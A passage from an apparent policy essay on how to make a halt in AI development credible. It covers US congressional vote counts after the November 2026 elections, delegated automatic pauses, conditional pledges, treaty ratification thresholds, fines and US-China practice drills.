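Voters are much keener on slowing AI development than either president is. Wiblin, who favours a slowdown himself, cites polling in which 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. But the polling doesn't show how many people would still support a halt that hurt their pensions. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the backlash against the Republicans in the November 2026 elections.

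By his count, Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators, a quarter of the total, and up to 40 Republican representatives, more than a fifth. Many Democrats may not want a halt either.

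Congress can do some useful things without an override. Wiblin thinks it could bar companies from training more powerful models until they can stop China from stealing their model weights, which would amount to a halt that each company could end by improving its security. He also wants hearings in which company staff testify under oath about which models they are training and with how much compute, which would be a better check on a company's pause than its own blog post.

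Wiblin guesses that it would take another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack to change Trump's mind or produce a majority large enough to override him. After such an incident, willingness to act could be 10 or 100 times greater, and voters might want politicians to punish AI companies. The chance that somebody orders a halt may therefore stay near zero for years and then jump within days. This is a reason to have a halt ready, but officials might then first use it when people are angry and few lawmakers understand the subject.

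### Making a halt credible

The most direct remedy is to take the decision away from the people who will be tempted to put it off. OpenAI does this on a small scale. When its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the teams on call have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, without anyone having to argue for stopping.

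The automatic 30-day pause suggested earlier would give training runs the same kind of default that the snapback gave sanctions on Iran. But OpenAI can change its own rule at any time, and a president can pressure an agency or ask Congress to repeal the law. Delegation still makes backing down more visible and so more embarrassing. Delegation would probably hold for the first days or weeks of a halt, but much less well over several years, because voters would expect elected politicians to take the decision back.

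Another remedy is a conditional pledge, in which a company or country promises to stop only if its rivals stop too. In the earlier example, the company would then risk $3 billion instead of $10 billion by keeping its word, and breaking it would cost $4 billion. This works only if someone can catch cheating early. Suppose the company could gain $8 billion by training in secret while its rivals stopped. Even if they later found out and the lost trust cost it $4 billion, it would still gain $4 billion overall.

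The condition also needs careful wording. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, which countries began signing in 1996, has never come into force because 44 named countries must all ratify it and several have not. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals needed only 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption, and it took effect in just over a year. For AI, a two-thirds threshold would be too low. Pilz and colleagues put the United States' share at 75% and China's at 15%, so the rule could bind the United States alone. The threshold would have to be above 85% to require both countries.

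Companies can get a conditional pledge more easily by asking for a law. OpenAI has called for California to amend its frontier AI law, SB 53, to require developers to monitor their models for potential serious incidents during training (OpenAI). Its competitors would then have to pay for monitoring too. A law would also avoid the antitrust problems of an agreement among competitors. No company has yet asked for a law that would make everyone stop training on a set condition.

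Penalties make a broken promise more expensive. The highest fine in H.R. 9917, $20 million a day, comes to $7.3 billion over a year. If Congress extended it to training, breaking the promise in the example would cost the company $11.3 billion instead of $4 billion, and the company would pause. But officials who are too nervous to order a halt will probably be too nervous to impose a fine like that. Companies' promises would be more convincing if they deposited money with an independent body beforehand and automatically lost it for breaking them, but nobody has persuaded companies to do so.

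Practice drills make a real halt less frightening by revealing what it costs and what breaks, though they can't show that a government would go through with one. The US-China alert channel would be the easiest place to start. A test message would force both governments to name the people on duty and agree on what counts as an incident. Each could then stop one declared training run for a day and let the other side check. At the chip price given earlier, stopping a run on 100,000 chips for a day would cost about $4.8 million. The stop would be even shorter than OpenAI's pauses, but two rivals would be stopping at the same time and checking each other.
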